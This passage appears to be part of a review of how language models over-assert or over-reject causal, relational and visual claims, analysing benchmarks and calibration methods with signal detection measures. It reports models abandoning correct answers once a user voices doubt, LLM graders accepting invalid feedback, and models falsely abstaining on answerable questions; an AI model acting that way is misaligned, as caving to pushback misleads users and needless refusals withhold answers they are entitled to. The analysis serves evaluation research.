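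GPT-3.5 rejected every invalid claim in CausalT3, although it had accepted false causes in all of Gao and colleagues' datasets. CausalT3's invalid claims are easier to spot because they rest on well-known fallacies. The story also often includes the reason for doubt, such as a drug being given to the sickest patients, whereas a news report rarely includes the reason two of its events are unrelated.

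In another experiment, Geng and colleagues gave six models 1,360 harder cases in which an association made a false causal claim tempting. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 17.3% of the claims, Llama 3.3 70B 15.1%, GPT-4 Turbo 12.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 7.7%, GPT-5.2 3.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.5%. Newer models generally over-asserted less. But the right answer was always no, so a model that rejects too much would also score well. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the Sonnet model that accepted only 60% of valid claims, its 1.5% may partly reflect a tendency to reject too much.

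Models do much worse under a different scoring rule. On 1,000 cases, Geng and colleagues checked whether a model named the flaw in the argument and then gave a conclusion that fitted it. Five models named the flaw in 77% to 91% of cases, but in about half of all cases they named it and still reached a conclusion that didn't fit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this 55.2% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with its 1.5% under the other rule, unless this rule also penalises some answers that don't endorse the claim. It probably does, because a good refusal in this benchmark must also ask for the missing information.

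A model may also become less cautious when its answer is challenged. Chang had five models judge 304 claims, then told them, whether they were right or wrong, "I suspect your answer may not be accurate." Claude 3.5 Haiku abandoned 76% of its correct answers, and its accuracy fell from 81.6% to 20.7%. The Sonnet model fell from 96.7% to 27.3%, while GPT-5.2 fell only from 87.8% to 84.5%. Chang describes the damage as correct rejections turning into endorsements. If so, the same model can reject too much when first asked and accept too much after a challenge.

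### When "it depends" is an option

Chang claims that GPT-5.2 is worse than the older GPT-4-Turbo at counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. GPT-5.2 rejected only 20% of the invalid counterfactuals, compared with 75% for GPT-4-Turbo. In one of the paper's tables, Chang describes GPT-5.2 as accepting invalid claims and inventing mechanisms to support them.

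But GPT-5.2 accepted very few claims. Models could answer "valid", "invalid" or "conditional" on this part of the test, and GPT-5.2 chose "conditional" 92% of the time. Chang's margin of error for this figure fits 92 answers out of 100, the number of counterfactual items in CausalT3. That leaves eight answers of "valid" or "invalid". Suppose 30 of the items were invalid claims. With a score of 20%, GPT-5.2 would have called six of them invalid, so it could have called at most two of the other 24 valid. Nearly all its errors on invalid claims would then be hedges, and Chang's text also blames hedging. The table is therefore wrong to list the 20% score under over-assertion.

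Another of the paper's tables puts GPT-5.2's excessive hedging at only 15%, with 59.5% of its answers correct. These figures can't describe the same 100 answers, because 59.5% of 100 isn't a whole number. Also, even if every correct answer was "conditional", at least 32 of the 92 hedges would have been wrong, which is well above 15%. Geng and colleagues list 200 counterfactual cases, so these figures may come from a larger set.

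The hedging may have been correct. In one story, Bob presses a red button and a machine beeps. Asked whether the machine would have stayed silent without Bob, GPT-5.2 answered that it depends on whether anything else could trigger the beep. Chang counts this as a failure and prefers GPT-4-Turbo's answer, "valid". Yet in another of Chang's examples, Alice presses a button and a light turns on. The correct label there is "conditional", for the same reason GPT-5.2 gave.

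A hedge on an invalid claim lowers the true negative rate, but it doesn't raise the false positive rate because unclear answers don't count toward it. If one model calls 80% of invalid claims valid and another hedges on the same 80%, both have a true negative rate of 20%, but their false positive rates are 80% and 0%. Similarly, a low true positive rate can mean that a model denies real causes or that it hedges on them. A model that always hedges scores 0% on both valid and invalid claims, so its class gap is zero and it looks perfectly balanced.

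### Questions that the data can't answer

Declining to answer is sometimes correct, and a test can check whether a model does so at the right times. *Missed abstention* means answering a question that the evidence can't settle. It corresponds to over-assertion, although the unsupported answer isn't always that a cause exists. *False abstention* means declining to answer a question that the evidence does settle, and it corresponds to rejecting too much.

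In *CausalityCheck*, Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) removed a key cause from some causal questions and asked 18 models whether each question contained enough information to answer. GPT-5.1 was right 85.5% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 82.3% and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro 79.4%, but these scores don't show whether the errors came from accepting questions that lacked information or rejecting questions that had enough. In a related task, the models judged whether a chain of causes was sound, and 14 of the 18 scored between 42% and 51%. If about half the chains were sound, such scores could come from guessing or from approving nearly every chain.

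*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) counts the two errors separately and includes the newest models of any study here. Each task has a story describing how several variables affect one another, and usually a table of data generated to match. The model can write and run code to analyse the data. Some questions ask for effects that no amount of such data could determine, and the correct response is to abstain.

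In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Subsoil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. The data therefore can't separate the effect of irrigation from the effect of the soil.

Twelve models each took a "realistic" exam of 100 tasks and a hard exam of 200 tasks three times. Ten models scored 100% on the realistic exam's simplest yes-or-no and multiple-choice items, which concern patterns in the data such as the direction of an association. The published percentages imply that there were only about three such items. Eight models scored at least 96% on a broader set of 18 items with definite answers.

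The models differed far more in when they abstained. Leban and colleagues express both errors as shares of a pool that grows with every false abstention. This makes the percentages hard to compare, so the table converts them into approximate error counts per run.

| Model | Realistic: missed (of 16) | Realistic: false | Hard: missed (of 56) | Hard: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
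| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7 | 1 | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 11 |
| GLM 5.3 | 9 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| K2-MoVA 36B-A4B | 7 | 2 | 13 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 28 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 | 28 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 9 | 1 | 24 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 11 | 1 | 31 | 14 |

GPT-6 Astra made almost no errors of either kind. Most of the other models answered too readily. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 answered about half of the hard exam's unanswerable questions but rarely abstained on answerable ones. Only GPT-5.5 had clearly more false abstentions than missed abstentions, and only on the hard exam. Claude Fable 5.1's eight misses on the realistic exam may overstate its readiness to answer, because Anthropic's safety filters blocked some of its responses and invalid responses count as misses.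 For the hard exam, Leban and colleagues first removed stories that triggered these filters.

Many of the missed abstentions involved *instruments*, variables that affect the outcome only through the supposed cause, as the subsidy affects erosion only through irrigation. Models often treated the instrument as a way to estimate the effect. Statisticians do this too, but to get the average effect they need a further assumption, such as that irrigation adds the same amount of erosion on every field. The story includes no such assumption, so Leban and colleagues score an estimate as an error. Some of these models may have applied a standard technique without stating the assumption, which is a milder fault than asserting a cause that isn't there.

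False abstentions were common in stories where an unmeasured factor again affects both the cause and the outcome, but the cause works entirely through an intermediate step that the data record. That step makes it possible to calculate the effect. On the hard exam's 30 tasks of this kind, the pass rate averaged 40.8%, ranging from 86.7% for GPT-6 Astra to 4.2% for Gemma 4 26B. These rates exaggerate the problem, because they count every needless abstention but leave out numerical estimates. Even so, both errors could come from a model answering whenever a story has an instrument and abstaining in any other story with an unmeasured common factor, rather than from a general leaning toward answering or abstaining.

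Whether a model abstained also varied between runs. On the hard exam, GLM 5.3 passed 89.7% of a fixed set of 97 items in at least one of its three runs, but 68.0% in all three. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, passing 94.8% in at least one run and 86.6% in all three.

Some models seem more likely to report that an effect can't be determined when asked whether it can be than when asked for its size or direction. The hard exam has eight questions that ask whether or how an effect can be determined when it can't be. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly reported this 87.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.2%. Another 22 questions ask for the size or direction of an effect that can't be determined. On those, Opus abstained only about 45% of the time and Gemini 36%. Claude Fable 5.1 showed no such drop, with 75.0% on the first set and 86.4% on the second. The two sets use different stories, so the comparison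 isn't exact.

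## Can the bias be removed, and does judgement improve?

Researchers can make a model assert fewer false causes by raising its threshold for saying yes, changing the question, or retraining the model. Any of these can shrink the class gap, but the model's judgement improves only if its discrimination, d′, rises.

### Subtracting the bias

One early remedy adjusts the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 was biased towards answers that were frequent in the prompt, near its end, or common in the training text. They estimated the combined bias by giving the model an input with no content.

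In their example, GPT-3 had to label film reviews as positive or negative. The prompt contained one labelled review of each kind, followed by "N/A" where a new review would normally go. An unbiased model would give each answer a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. For a real review, the method divides the probability of each answer by the probability that the same answer got for "N/A", then picks the larger result. If *p* is the probability of "Positive" for a real review, the corrected model answers "Positive" only when

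*p* / 0.618 > (1 − *p*) / 0.382,

which holds when *p* is above 0.618. The correction therefore raises the threshold from 50% to 61.8%, and it needs no labelled data. On some tasks it improved average accuracy by up to 30 points.

Using "N/A" as a neutral input to measure the bias may not work for questions about two events. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found that when a question compares two texts and both are "N/A", the model tends to answer that one follows from the other, apparently because the texts match. Their method instead averages the model's scores over a batch of real questions and subtracts that average from each score.

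Batch averaging needs no labels either, but it sets the threshold too low when few pairs are causal, because the average then mostly reflects non-causal pairs. In EventStoryLine, about 18% of the pairs are causal. By the formulas of signal detection theory, a model with GPT-4's estimated discrimination on that dataset would, after correction, still answer yes to about 40% of the non-causal pairs and nearly half of all pairs.

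Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, average the scores over a small labelled set with equal numbers of each answer, which puts the threshold midway between the average scores of the two classes. They tested 12 open models and found that 100 labelled questions were usually enough. On the yes-or-no questions, the models leaned toward no before the correction. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after the correction for two versions of Llama3.1-8B, one of which was further trained to follow instructions.

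| Yes-or-no questions | Original model | Instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.2 → 86.6 | 78.8 → 84.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 59.0 → 87.9 | 86.6 → 88.7 |
| Properties of things | 79.0 → 87.0 | 86.3 → 86.3 |
| Everyday situations | 65.9 → 72.5 | 75.0 → 75.5 |

### Why a constant shift can't improve judgement

A change of threshold can explain all of the original model's 29-point gain in reading comprehension, without any improvement in judgement. Before the correction, the model gave the same answer, presumably no, to about 91% of the questions. If that answer was no, its 59% accuracy implies that it got nearly all the no items right but only about 18% of the yes items. After the correction, its accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 2.3 at a neutral threshold. With that d′, a model that accepted only 18% of the yes items would wrongly accept fewer than one in 1,000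 of the no items. This fits the results before the correction, when the model could already tell the items apart but its threshold kept its accuracy low.

A constant shift can't improve discrimination because it subtracts the same amount from every score. If a model scores "killed" and "trapped" as more causal than "earthquake" and "killed", it will still do so after the shift. The order of the scores determines the whole ROC curve, so the shift only moves the model to another point on the same curve. A correction that varied between questions could change the order, but RBCorr uses one correction for a whole dataset.

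That correction also has to be measured again for each new setting. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. By this standard, only 22% of corrections worked on another dataset, and 10% worked on another model or another form of prompt. The method also needs the probabilities of the answer words, which developers of closed models may not provide.

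Telling a model how common causal relations are would be an easier way to move its threshold for saying yes, but this could fail on models that say yes to nearly everything. In Laubrock's experiment on AI-written texts, changing the stated share had no effect in a third of the comparisons because the model gave almost every text the same answer.

Retraining can also merely shift a model's threshold for saying yes. Dong and colleagues altered the internal activity of four models to make them more likely to act, then trained unaltered copies to reproduce the altered models' answers. The copies became more likely to say yes, but their discrimination did not change significantly. The shift carried over to six other tests. Mean class accuracy on these tests usually rose, by up to six points, when a model had started out too reluctant to act. It often fell, once by about ten points, when the model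 had started out too ready to act. Correcting yes-bias would require the opposite shift, which could harm a model that already rejects too much.

Training on correct answers did improve discrimination, and it raised the same models' accuracy on new questions of the same kind by 17 to 24 points. The better discrimination did not carry over to the other tests.

### Asking what would have happened otherwise

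Zhao, Li and colleagues change the question instead of the threshold. In one of their examples, a man is remanded in custody after being charged with murdering his mother and sister. For the factual question, they ask the model which event came first and whether it caused the later one. For the counterfactual question, they ask whether the later event would still occur if the earlier one had not happened and everything unaffected by it stayed the same.

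GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen2.5-14B both answer each question five times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. *P*₁ is the share of the ten factual answers in which the earlier event leads to the later one, and *P*₂ is the share of the ten counterfactual answers in which the later event happens anyway. The method's answer is "causal" if *P*₁ − *P*₂ is above zero. Suppose eight factual answers say that the charge led to custody, and three counterfactual answers say that the man would have been in custody anyway. The difference is 0.5, so the answer is "causal". If both counts are eight, the difference is zero and the answer is "non-causal".

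The subtraction works much like a reversed question. A yes to the counterfactual question counts against a cause, so a bias toward the word "yes" largely cancels out because it raises both shares. A tendency to assert causes however the question is worded would not cancel out.

The table gives the average class gap, ignoring its sign, and the average accuracy across the three groups of document lengths.

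| Method | Average gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo alone | 23.8 | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B alone | 28.3 | 69.3% |
| Majority vote of the two | 28.7 | 69.1% |
| Counterfactual comparison | 11.6 | 72.5% |
| Counterfactual comparison, with Llama3.1-8B added | 11.7 | 73.6% |

The counterfactual comparison more than halved the gap and improved accuracy by about three points. The gap still varied with document length, from −7.2 points on short documents to +19.5 on long ones.

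GPT-3.5-turbo leans toward yes and Qwen2.5-14B toward no, so pooling them could balance the answers without any counterfactual question. The majority vote tested this and did no better than Qwen2.5-14B alone. But Zhao, Li and colleagues don't say how they settled ties, which matters when two models disagree. If they counted ties as "non-causal", the vote would lean toward no, as Qwen2.5-14B does. They also didn't try the counterfactual comparison with a single model, so their results don't show whether it works without pooling.

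The method seems to improve judgement a little. From short to long documents, its estimated d′ is 1.29, 1.20 and 1.17, compared with 0.96, 1.25 and 1.14 for Qwen2.5-14B alone. If we also count the groups by number of events and by distance, the method has a higher d′ than the better of the two models in seven of nine groups, and the average gain across all nine is about 0.1. Most of the individual differences are within the margin of error. The averages also suggest a gain in d′ of 0.1 to 0.3 over the majority vote.

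### Asking about more than necessity

A counterfactual question can itself produce a false yes. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a train that entered a railway cutting, ran into slipped soil and derailed. The train would not have derailed there if it had not entered the cutting, but the pair "entered" and "derailed" is labelled non-causal. The model still answered yes when a prompt led it through the order of events, necessity and sufficiency.

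In MEFA, their six-question method, the model answers a separate question on each of these points and states its confidence in each answer. It also rates how strongly the events depend on each other. Depending on whether the events share a sentence, it either looks for causal words or checks whether both words refer to the same event. The formula for the final score gives extra weight to pieces of evidence that support each other. For the train, the model was 70% confident that entering the cutting was necessary but only 10% confident that it was sufficient, and it rated the dependence as weak. The score of 0.18 was below the threshold of 0.27, so MEFA's answer was no.

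Zeng and colleagues also tried a stricter version that asserted a cause only if all the answers agreed. With Qwen2.5-32B on Causal-TimeBank, the strict version found 33.3% of the causal pairs, compared with 89.5% for MEFA. It rejects a real cause if even one answer is wrong, but MEFA's combined score allows some disagreement.

MEFA may improve judgement, but the published figures are too inconsistent to tell by how much. With GPT-4o-mini on Causal-TimeBank, MEFA raised precision from 15.4% to 38.7% and lowered recall from 77.8% to 65.7%. An F1 calculated from these averages would be about 49%, but the reported F1 is 33.6%. Averaging over five random samples, each with only about 30 causal pairs, can produce this gap, and the gap makes the accuracy on each class unreliable.

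SERE, Hao and colleagues' method for choosing examples, leaves the question unchanged. It selects examples by comparing the grammar of the sentences and the chains of concepts that link the two events in a database of general knowledge. It also uses a language model to identify the pattern of causation, such as a direct link or a chain.

SERE mainly moved the threshold for answering yes. If causal pairs are as common as in Gao and colleagues' versions of the datasets, GPT-4o-mini went from a bias toward yes to a bias toward no on all three datasets. Its estimated d′ rose from 1.05 to 1.21 on EventStoryLine and from 0.68 to 0.98 on Causal-TimeBank, but fell from 1.06 to 0.92 on MAVEN-ERE. Gemini 1.5 Pro's d′ also rose on the first two datasets, which are both news collections, and fell on MAVEN-ERE.

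### Training small models on written reasoning

Zhao and Yan retrained small models on *reasoning traces*, written explanations that work through a question and end with an answer. To find out which kind of trace helps most, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on several kinds and compared the resulting CHR on four topics held out from training.

| Training traces | Average length in tokens | CHR |
|---|---|---|
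| None | – | 84.55 |
| By Qwen2.5-7B | 242 | 59.79 |
| By Llama3.1-8B | 317 | 34.68 |
| By Llama3.1-8B, following examples from a larger model | 482 | 30.60 |
| The same, rewritten by Qwen2.5-1.5B | not reported | 24.42 |

These tests led to two criteria for traces. First, a trace should explain the passage fully, with enough reasoning steps. Second, it should resemble the trained model's own writing, without an increase in perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model.

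The evidence for both criteria is limited. The traces differ in author as well as length, so length may not explain the improvement. Rewriting the medium-length traces raised perplexity only from 2.35 to 2.36, but raised CHR from 34.68 to 42.81. A revised instruction lowered perplexity to 2.34 and CHR to 33.77. Such small changes in perplexity are unlikely to explain changes of eight or nine points in CHR.

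For the final method, a large model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, wrote one example for a causal pair and one for a non-causal pair. A small model, Llama3.1-8B, followed these examples to write traces for the training pairs, and Zhao and Yan kept only the traces that reached the correct answer. The small model then rewrote each kept trace in its own words. If the rewritten version reached a wrong answer, they used the original.

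They trained and tested on different EventStoryLine topics, rotating the topics so that every pair was used for testing once. For the other tests, they used the model from the first rotation. The table shows results before and after training. The class accuracies and d′ are calculated from the published CHR and mean class accuracy.

| Model and test | Causal pairs right (%) | Non-causal pairs right (%) | Mean class accuracy (%) | d′ |
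|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B** | | | | |
| EventStoryLine, same sentence | 94.7 → 69.1 | 11.2 → 62.9 | 53.0 → 66.0 | 0.40 → 0.83 |
| Causal-TimeBank | 93.8 → 72.5 | 9.3 → 61.1 | 51.5 → 66.8 | 0.21 → 0.88 |
| MAVEN-ERE | 94.8 → 70.5 | 10.2 → 59.4 | 52.5 → 64.9 | 0.36 → 0.78 |
| EventStoryLine, different sentences | 87.0 → 70.6 | 32.5 → 69.1 | 59.8 → 69.9 | 0.67 → 1.04 |
| **Llama3.2-1B** | | | | |
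| EventStoryLine, same sentence | 93.8 → 68.0 | 17.4 → 58.9 | 55.6 → 63.4 | 0.60 → 0.69 |
| Causal-TimeBank | 79.7 → 63.6 | 12.0 → 59.4 | 45.9 → 61.5 | −0.34 → 0.59 |
| MAVEN-ERE | 87.7 → 66.8 | 13.9 → 58.9 | 50.8 → 62.9 | 0.07 → 0.66 |
| EventStoryLine, different sentences | 98.6 → 61.7 | 4.7 → 57.2 | 51.6 → 59.5 | 0.51 → 0.48 |

Training nearly removed the class gap. On same-sentence pairs in EventStoryLine, Qwen2.5-1.5B's CHR fell from 83.54 to 6.26 and Llama3.2-1B's from 76.43 to 9.14. Both models also correctly answered no to the question about Lindsay Lohan's lawyer, which they had got wrong before.

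### How much of the change was judgement?

For Qwen2.5-1.5B on same-sentence pairs in EventStoryLine, training moved the criterion, c, from about −1.42 to −0.09, which is almost neutral, and roughly doubled d′. Moving the threshold alone would have brought CHR close to zero and mean class accuracy to about 58%. The trained model reached 66%, so by this estimate better judgement accounts for roughly eight of the 13 points gained. The figures are approximate because they pool results from five rounds of training and testing.

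The estimate also assumes that the evidence varies equally for causal and non-causal pairs. If it doesn't, the results before and after training could lie on the same ROC curve, in which case training would have moved only the threshold. This would require a slope of about 0.73, which is within the range Cacioli found for factual questions but well below the slope suggested by text-davinci-003's results on EventStoryLine. The comparison with the untrained model therefore can't show whether judgement improved.

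Zhao and Yan's test without the rewriting step gives better evidence. Without rewriting, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a mean class accuracy of only 56.51%. The paper gives its CHR as 30.39 in the text but 23.39 in the table. If the table is correct, the model accepted 68% of the causal pairs and 55% of the non-causal ones. With rewriting, it accepted 69% and 37%, so it did better on both kinds of pair, whatever the shape of the distributions. If the text is correct, rewriting lowered accuracy on causal pairs by less than three percentage points and raised it on non-causal pairs by more than 21.

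Without rewriting, d′ was about 0.35 by either figure, no higher than before training, so the long traces cut CHR by more than 50 points without any sign of better judgement. Llama3.2-1B's d′ fell from 0.60 to 0.28 without rewriting, although its CHR dropped from 76 to 17.

Even with rewriting, Llama3.2-1B's judgement improved less consistently than Qwen2.5-1.5B's. Its d′ barely changed on either kind of EventStoryLine pair but rose a lot on the other two datasets. Some of that gain may come from clearer answers. Before training, the model's mean class accuracy on Causal-TimeBank was below 50%, which suggests that many of its responses contained no usable yes or no.

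The gains on Causal-TimeBank and MAVEN-ERE show that training on one dataset can help on others with different definitions of a cause. The test on pairs from different sentences is less independent of the training data, because it almost certainly includes news stories from the training topics. Its 3,000 causal pairs are too many to have come only from the four topics held out in the first round.

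Zhao and Yan also tried to mislead the trained models by stating in the prompt that causal pairs were unrelated and that non-causal pairs were related. Mean class accuracy fell by only about three points in both models. Zhao and Yan didn't report this test on the untrained models, so it isn't clear whether training made the models harder to mislead.

### Errors that remain

After training, about 29% of the causes that Qwen2.5-1.5B asserted on EventStoryLine were real, up from 19% before. The share is still low because non-causal pairs are so common in that dataset. On Causal-TimeBank, where causal pairs are much rarer, it would be about 7%.

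The choice of training examples may explain some of the remaining errors. By Zhao and Yan's counts, the training data included about 84% of the available causal pairs but only 43% of the non-causal ones. The rest were excluded because Llama3.1-8B did not produce a usable trace with the right answer. The small model was therefore rarely trained on non-causal pairs that were difficult for Llama3.1-8B, which are probably the most likely to draw a false yes.

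Reasoning traces worked much better than labels alone for Qwen2.5-1.5B. When Zhao and Yan trained it only on yes-or-no labels, its CHR fell to 66.67 and its mean class accuracy rose to 56.74%. But labels were enough for the much smaller BERT. Its d′ was 1.22 in Gao and colleagues' tests on EventStoryLine, compared with 0.83 for Qwen2.5-1.5B after training on traces. This comparison is rough because the two teams split the data differently.

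## Does the same distortion occur outside causal questions?

Language models also assert too much in other tasks where the right answer may be that nothing is there. They assign relations to unrelated things in a text, report objects that a picture doesn't contain, and mark wrong answers as correct.

### Forcing unrelated pairs into a type

In relation extraction, a model reads a sentence with two marked things, such as a person and a company, and picks the relation between them from a fixed list. The list usually includes "no relation" for pairs that no other label fits. A model that picks any other label for such a pair asserts a relation that isn't there.

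Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement*, tested Qwen2.5-14B on SciERC, a collection of abstracts from AI conferences. For each pair of scientific terms, the model could choose one of seven relations, such as "used for" or "part of", or answer "no relation". Of the 1,475 unrelated pairs, it labelled only 45 "no relation" and gave the other 1,430, or 96.9%, a relation. It labelled none of the 980 related pairs "no relation".

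The 96.9% is a false positive rate, which Yang and colleagues call the hallucination rate. Across eight datasets, the same model's rate ranged from 56% on TACRED (news and web text) to 100% on NYT11 (news). A version with five times as many parameters still had a rate of 87% on SciERC, so size alone helped little.

The hallucination rate alone doesn't show how many real relations a model misses. Yang and colleagues also report how often a "no relation" answer was right, so we can estimate how many related pairs each model recognised as related, whatever type it gave them. DEPTH, in the table, is their own method. It shortens the sentence to the words that link the two terms grammatically, uses a model trained with rewards for correct labels, and then rechecks all the pairs in a sentence together.

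| Model and method on SciERC | Related pairs recognised (%) | Unrelated pairs recognised (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, no examples | 100 | 3 | unknown |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DEPTH | 65 | 87 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, no examples | 99 | 13 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, worked examples | 68 | 67 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, trained on labelled pairs | 90 | 89 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, DEPTH | 87 | 95 | 2.7 |

Worked examples cut the larger model's hallucination rate from 87% to 33%, but the model then rejected about a third of the real relations, and its estimated discrimination fell. Training raised discrimination greatly. With DEPTH, the smaller model had a hallucination rate of only 13%, partly because DEPTH biased it toward answering that no relation exists, and it missed 35% of the related pairs.

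### Leaving "no relation" out of F1

A model's F1 in relation extraction depends heavily on how researchers treat unrelated pairs. These are the scores Qwen2.5-14B can get on SciERC without worked examples, next to the scores of a model that always answers "no relation".

| Treatment of unrelated pairs | Qwen2.5-14B | Always "no relation" |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the test | 37.7% | – |
| In the test, but "no relation" left out of the F1 average | 22.8% | 0% |
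| In the test, and "no relation" counted like any other label | 17.2% | 60.1% |

Over-assertion can't show up in a test that contains only related pairs. The model found about as many correct relations in the full test as in the shorter one (377 and 361), but it produced far more false positives (1,955 and 576).

Most researchers keep the unrelated pairs in the test but leave "no relation" out of the average. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) does this because "no relation" is the right answer for 78.6% of TACRED, so a model could otherwise score 78.6% by always giving that answer. Under this convention, asserting a relation for an unrelated pair still counts as a false positive, and answering "no relation" for a related pair counts as a miss. Correctly answering "no relation" adds nothing to the score, as in ordinary F1.

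If "no relation" counts like any other label and every pair has equal weight, F1 equals accuracy. Yang and colleagues seem to use this version in their main comparison, because the F1 they report for the untrained model on SciERC, 17.3%, nearly matches the 17.2% of pairs it labelled correctly. Always answering "no relation" would score about 60%, so DEPTH's F1 of 76.3% is less impressive than it looks beside 17.3%.

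Researchers can also average scores so that every label counts equally, however rare it is. *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (2026) reports scores averaged in several ways for relations between terms in research papers. Of its 15,575 pairs from abstracts, 14,048 are labelled "irrelevant", meaning "no relation". GPT-5 mini, prompted to reason step by step, scored 56.7% when every pair counted equally, 23.8% when every label counted equally, and 18.1% when the average across labels excluded "irrelevant". Always answering "irrelevant" would score 90.2% on the first measure. GPT-5 mini's scores imply that it asserted a relation for roughly 45% of the unrelated pairs.

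The usual F1 score doesn't show whether a model asserts false relations, misses real ones or confuses one type with another. On TACRED, Christou and Tsoumakas report scores of 53% for GPT-5.4 and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 69% for a version of Llama3.2-3B that they trained for the task. Asserting false relations may account for part of the difference. Their standard prompt may have encouraged this, because the phrase "that holds between the two mentioned entities" presupposes that there is a relation.

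Raw error counts can mislead too. In the study of research papers, each round of testing on abstracts had about nine times as many unrelated pairs as related ones. A version of Google's T5 trained for the task asserted about 61 false relations per round and missed 55 real ones. *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* concludes that T5 has a greater tendency to assign relations to irrelevant pairs. But T5 wrongly accepted 2% of the unrelated pairs and wrongly rejected 18% of the related ones, so it leaned toward "irrelevant", though less than Llama 2, which wrongly rejected 26% of the related pairs.

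### When "no relation" means "none of these"

Aguda, Wilson and colleagues (2025) report the opposite bias in *Conservative Bias in Large Language Models*. They argue that models often answer "no relation" when the list of labels they can choose from lacks a suitable one. For example, a model's reasoning may mention that one party owns shares in the other, but it answers "no relation" because the list doesn't include "shareholder of". They conclude that this happens twice as often as hallucination.

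Their figures don't support that conclusion in general. They give hallucinations as a share of all pairs, but cautious answers as a share of only the cases where the model chose "no relation" for lack of a better label. As shares of all pairs, at the lower of the two temperatures, GPT-4's cautious answers on financial reports come to about 0.7% and its hallucinations to 0.04%. On TACRED, cautious answers come to about 0.1% and hallucinations to 15.5%. Every pair in the test was labelled "no relation", so the cautious answers were correct by the labels, and the test couldn't show whether the models miss real relations.

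The experiment is more useful as evidence of what the "no relation" label means. When GPT-4 could propose a new relation if nothing on the list fitted, it did so for about 10% of the pairs from financial reports and 28% of those from TACRED. Without a list, it named a new relation for about 82% of the pairs in both collections. Many of these pairs probably do have some relation that the datasets' makers chose not to include. "No relation" often means only that none of the listed relations applies, whereas a non-causal label is at least meant to rule out one particular relation. Stretching "part of" to cover a loose connection is a different mistake from inventing a connection, but both raise the false positive rate.

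### Objects that aren't in the picture

Researchers have long reported yes-bias openly in tests of models that answer questions about images. The best known of these tests is POPE, from *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), a balanced set of questions about whether a named object is in an image.

POPE chooses the absent objects in three ways. The random version draws them at random from all the objects not in the image. The popular version uses absent objects that are common across the image collection. The adversarial version uses absent objects that often appear together with the things in the image, so a picture of a plate might come with a question about a fork.

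Besides accuracy and F1, POPE reports the yes-ratio, the share of a model's answers that are yes. It should be 50%, and a higher ratio means the class gap is positive. The table shows the results for InstructBLIP, one of the better models of the time. The two middle columns are calculated from its published recall and yes-ratio.

| Version of POPE | Present objects recognised | Absent objects rejected | Yes-ratio |
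|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.1% | 82.0% | 56.6% |
| Popular | 95.1% | 70.4% | 62.4% |
| Adversarial | 95.1% | 49.1% | 73.0% |

The questions about present objects are the same in all three versions, so only the absent objects differ. The model's yes-ratio rose by 16 points because the absent objects became more plausible, which can happen without the model becoming more inclined to say yes. Sensitivity (d′) fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. The criterion also moved, from −0.4 to −0.8, but it would move even if the model's threshold stayed fixed, because it is measured from the midpoint between present and absent cases, and that midpoint shifted.

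Non-causal pairs in a news story resemble the adversarial version of POPE, so some of the class gap in event causality identification could have the same cause. Missing labels are also a problem in POPE, which relies on existing image annotations. If the annotators overlooked a fork, a model that correctly answers yes when asked about it is marked wrong.

Later tests cover relations between objects. *ChainMPQ* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing relation hallucination, describes it as recognising the objects correctly but getting the relationship between them wrong. For example, a model might recognise a dog and a sofa but place the dog on the sofa when it is lying beside it. The MMRel benchmark has more than 10,000 questions about positions, actions and comparisons. Another benchmark represents a model's claims as triplets of two objects and a relation, and so assesses errors about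 objects and relations together.

*ChainMPQ* cites an estimate that nearly 40% of hallucinations in models of this kind concern relations. That figure measures how common these errors are, but not whether yes-bias causes them. By this definition, a model that puts the dog in the wrong place has hallucinated a relation even if it answers no as readily as yes.

### Graders that agree too easily

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. A grader that marks a wrong answer as correct asserts that the answer matches the task when it doesn't.

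*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged whether each piece of feedback, including its own, was valid. People checked the feedback from six of the models and found about 92% of it valid.

Most of the graders accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. Overall accuracy hides the bias because most of the feedback is valid, just as it hides yes-bias on causal questions when most of the pairs are causal. On this feedback, a grader that accepted 96% of the valid items and rejected 25% of the invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that called everything valid.

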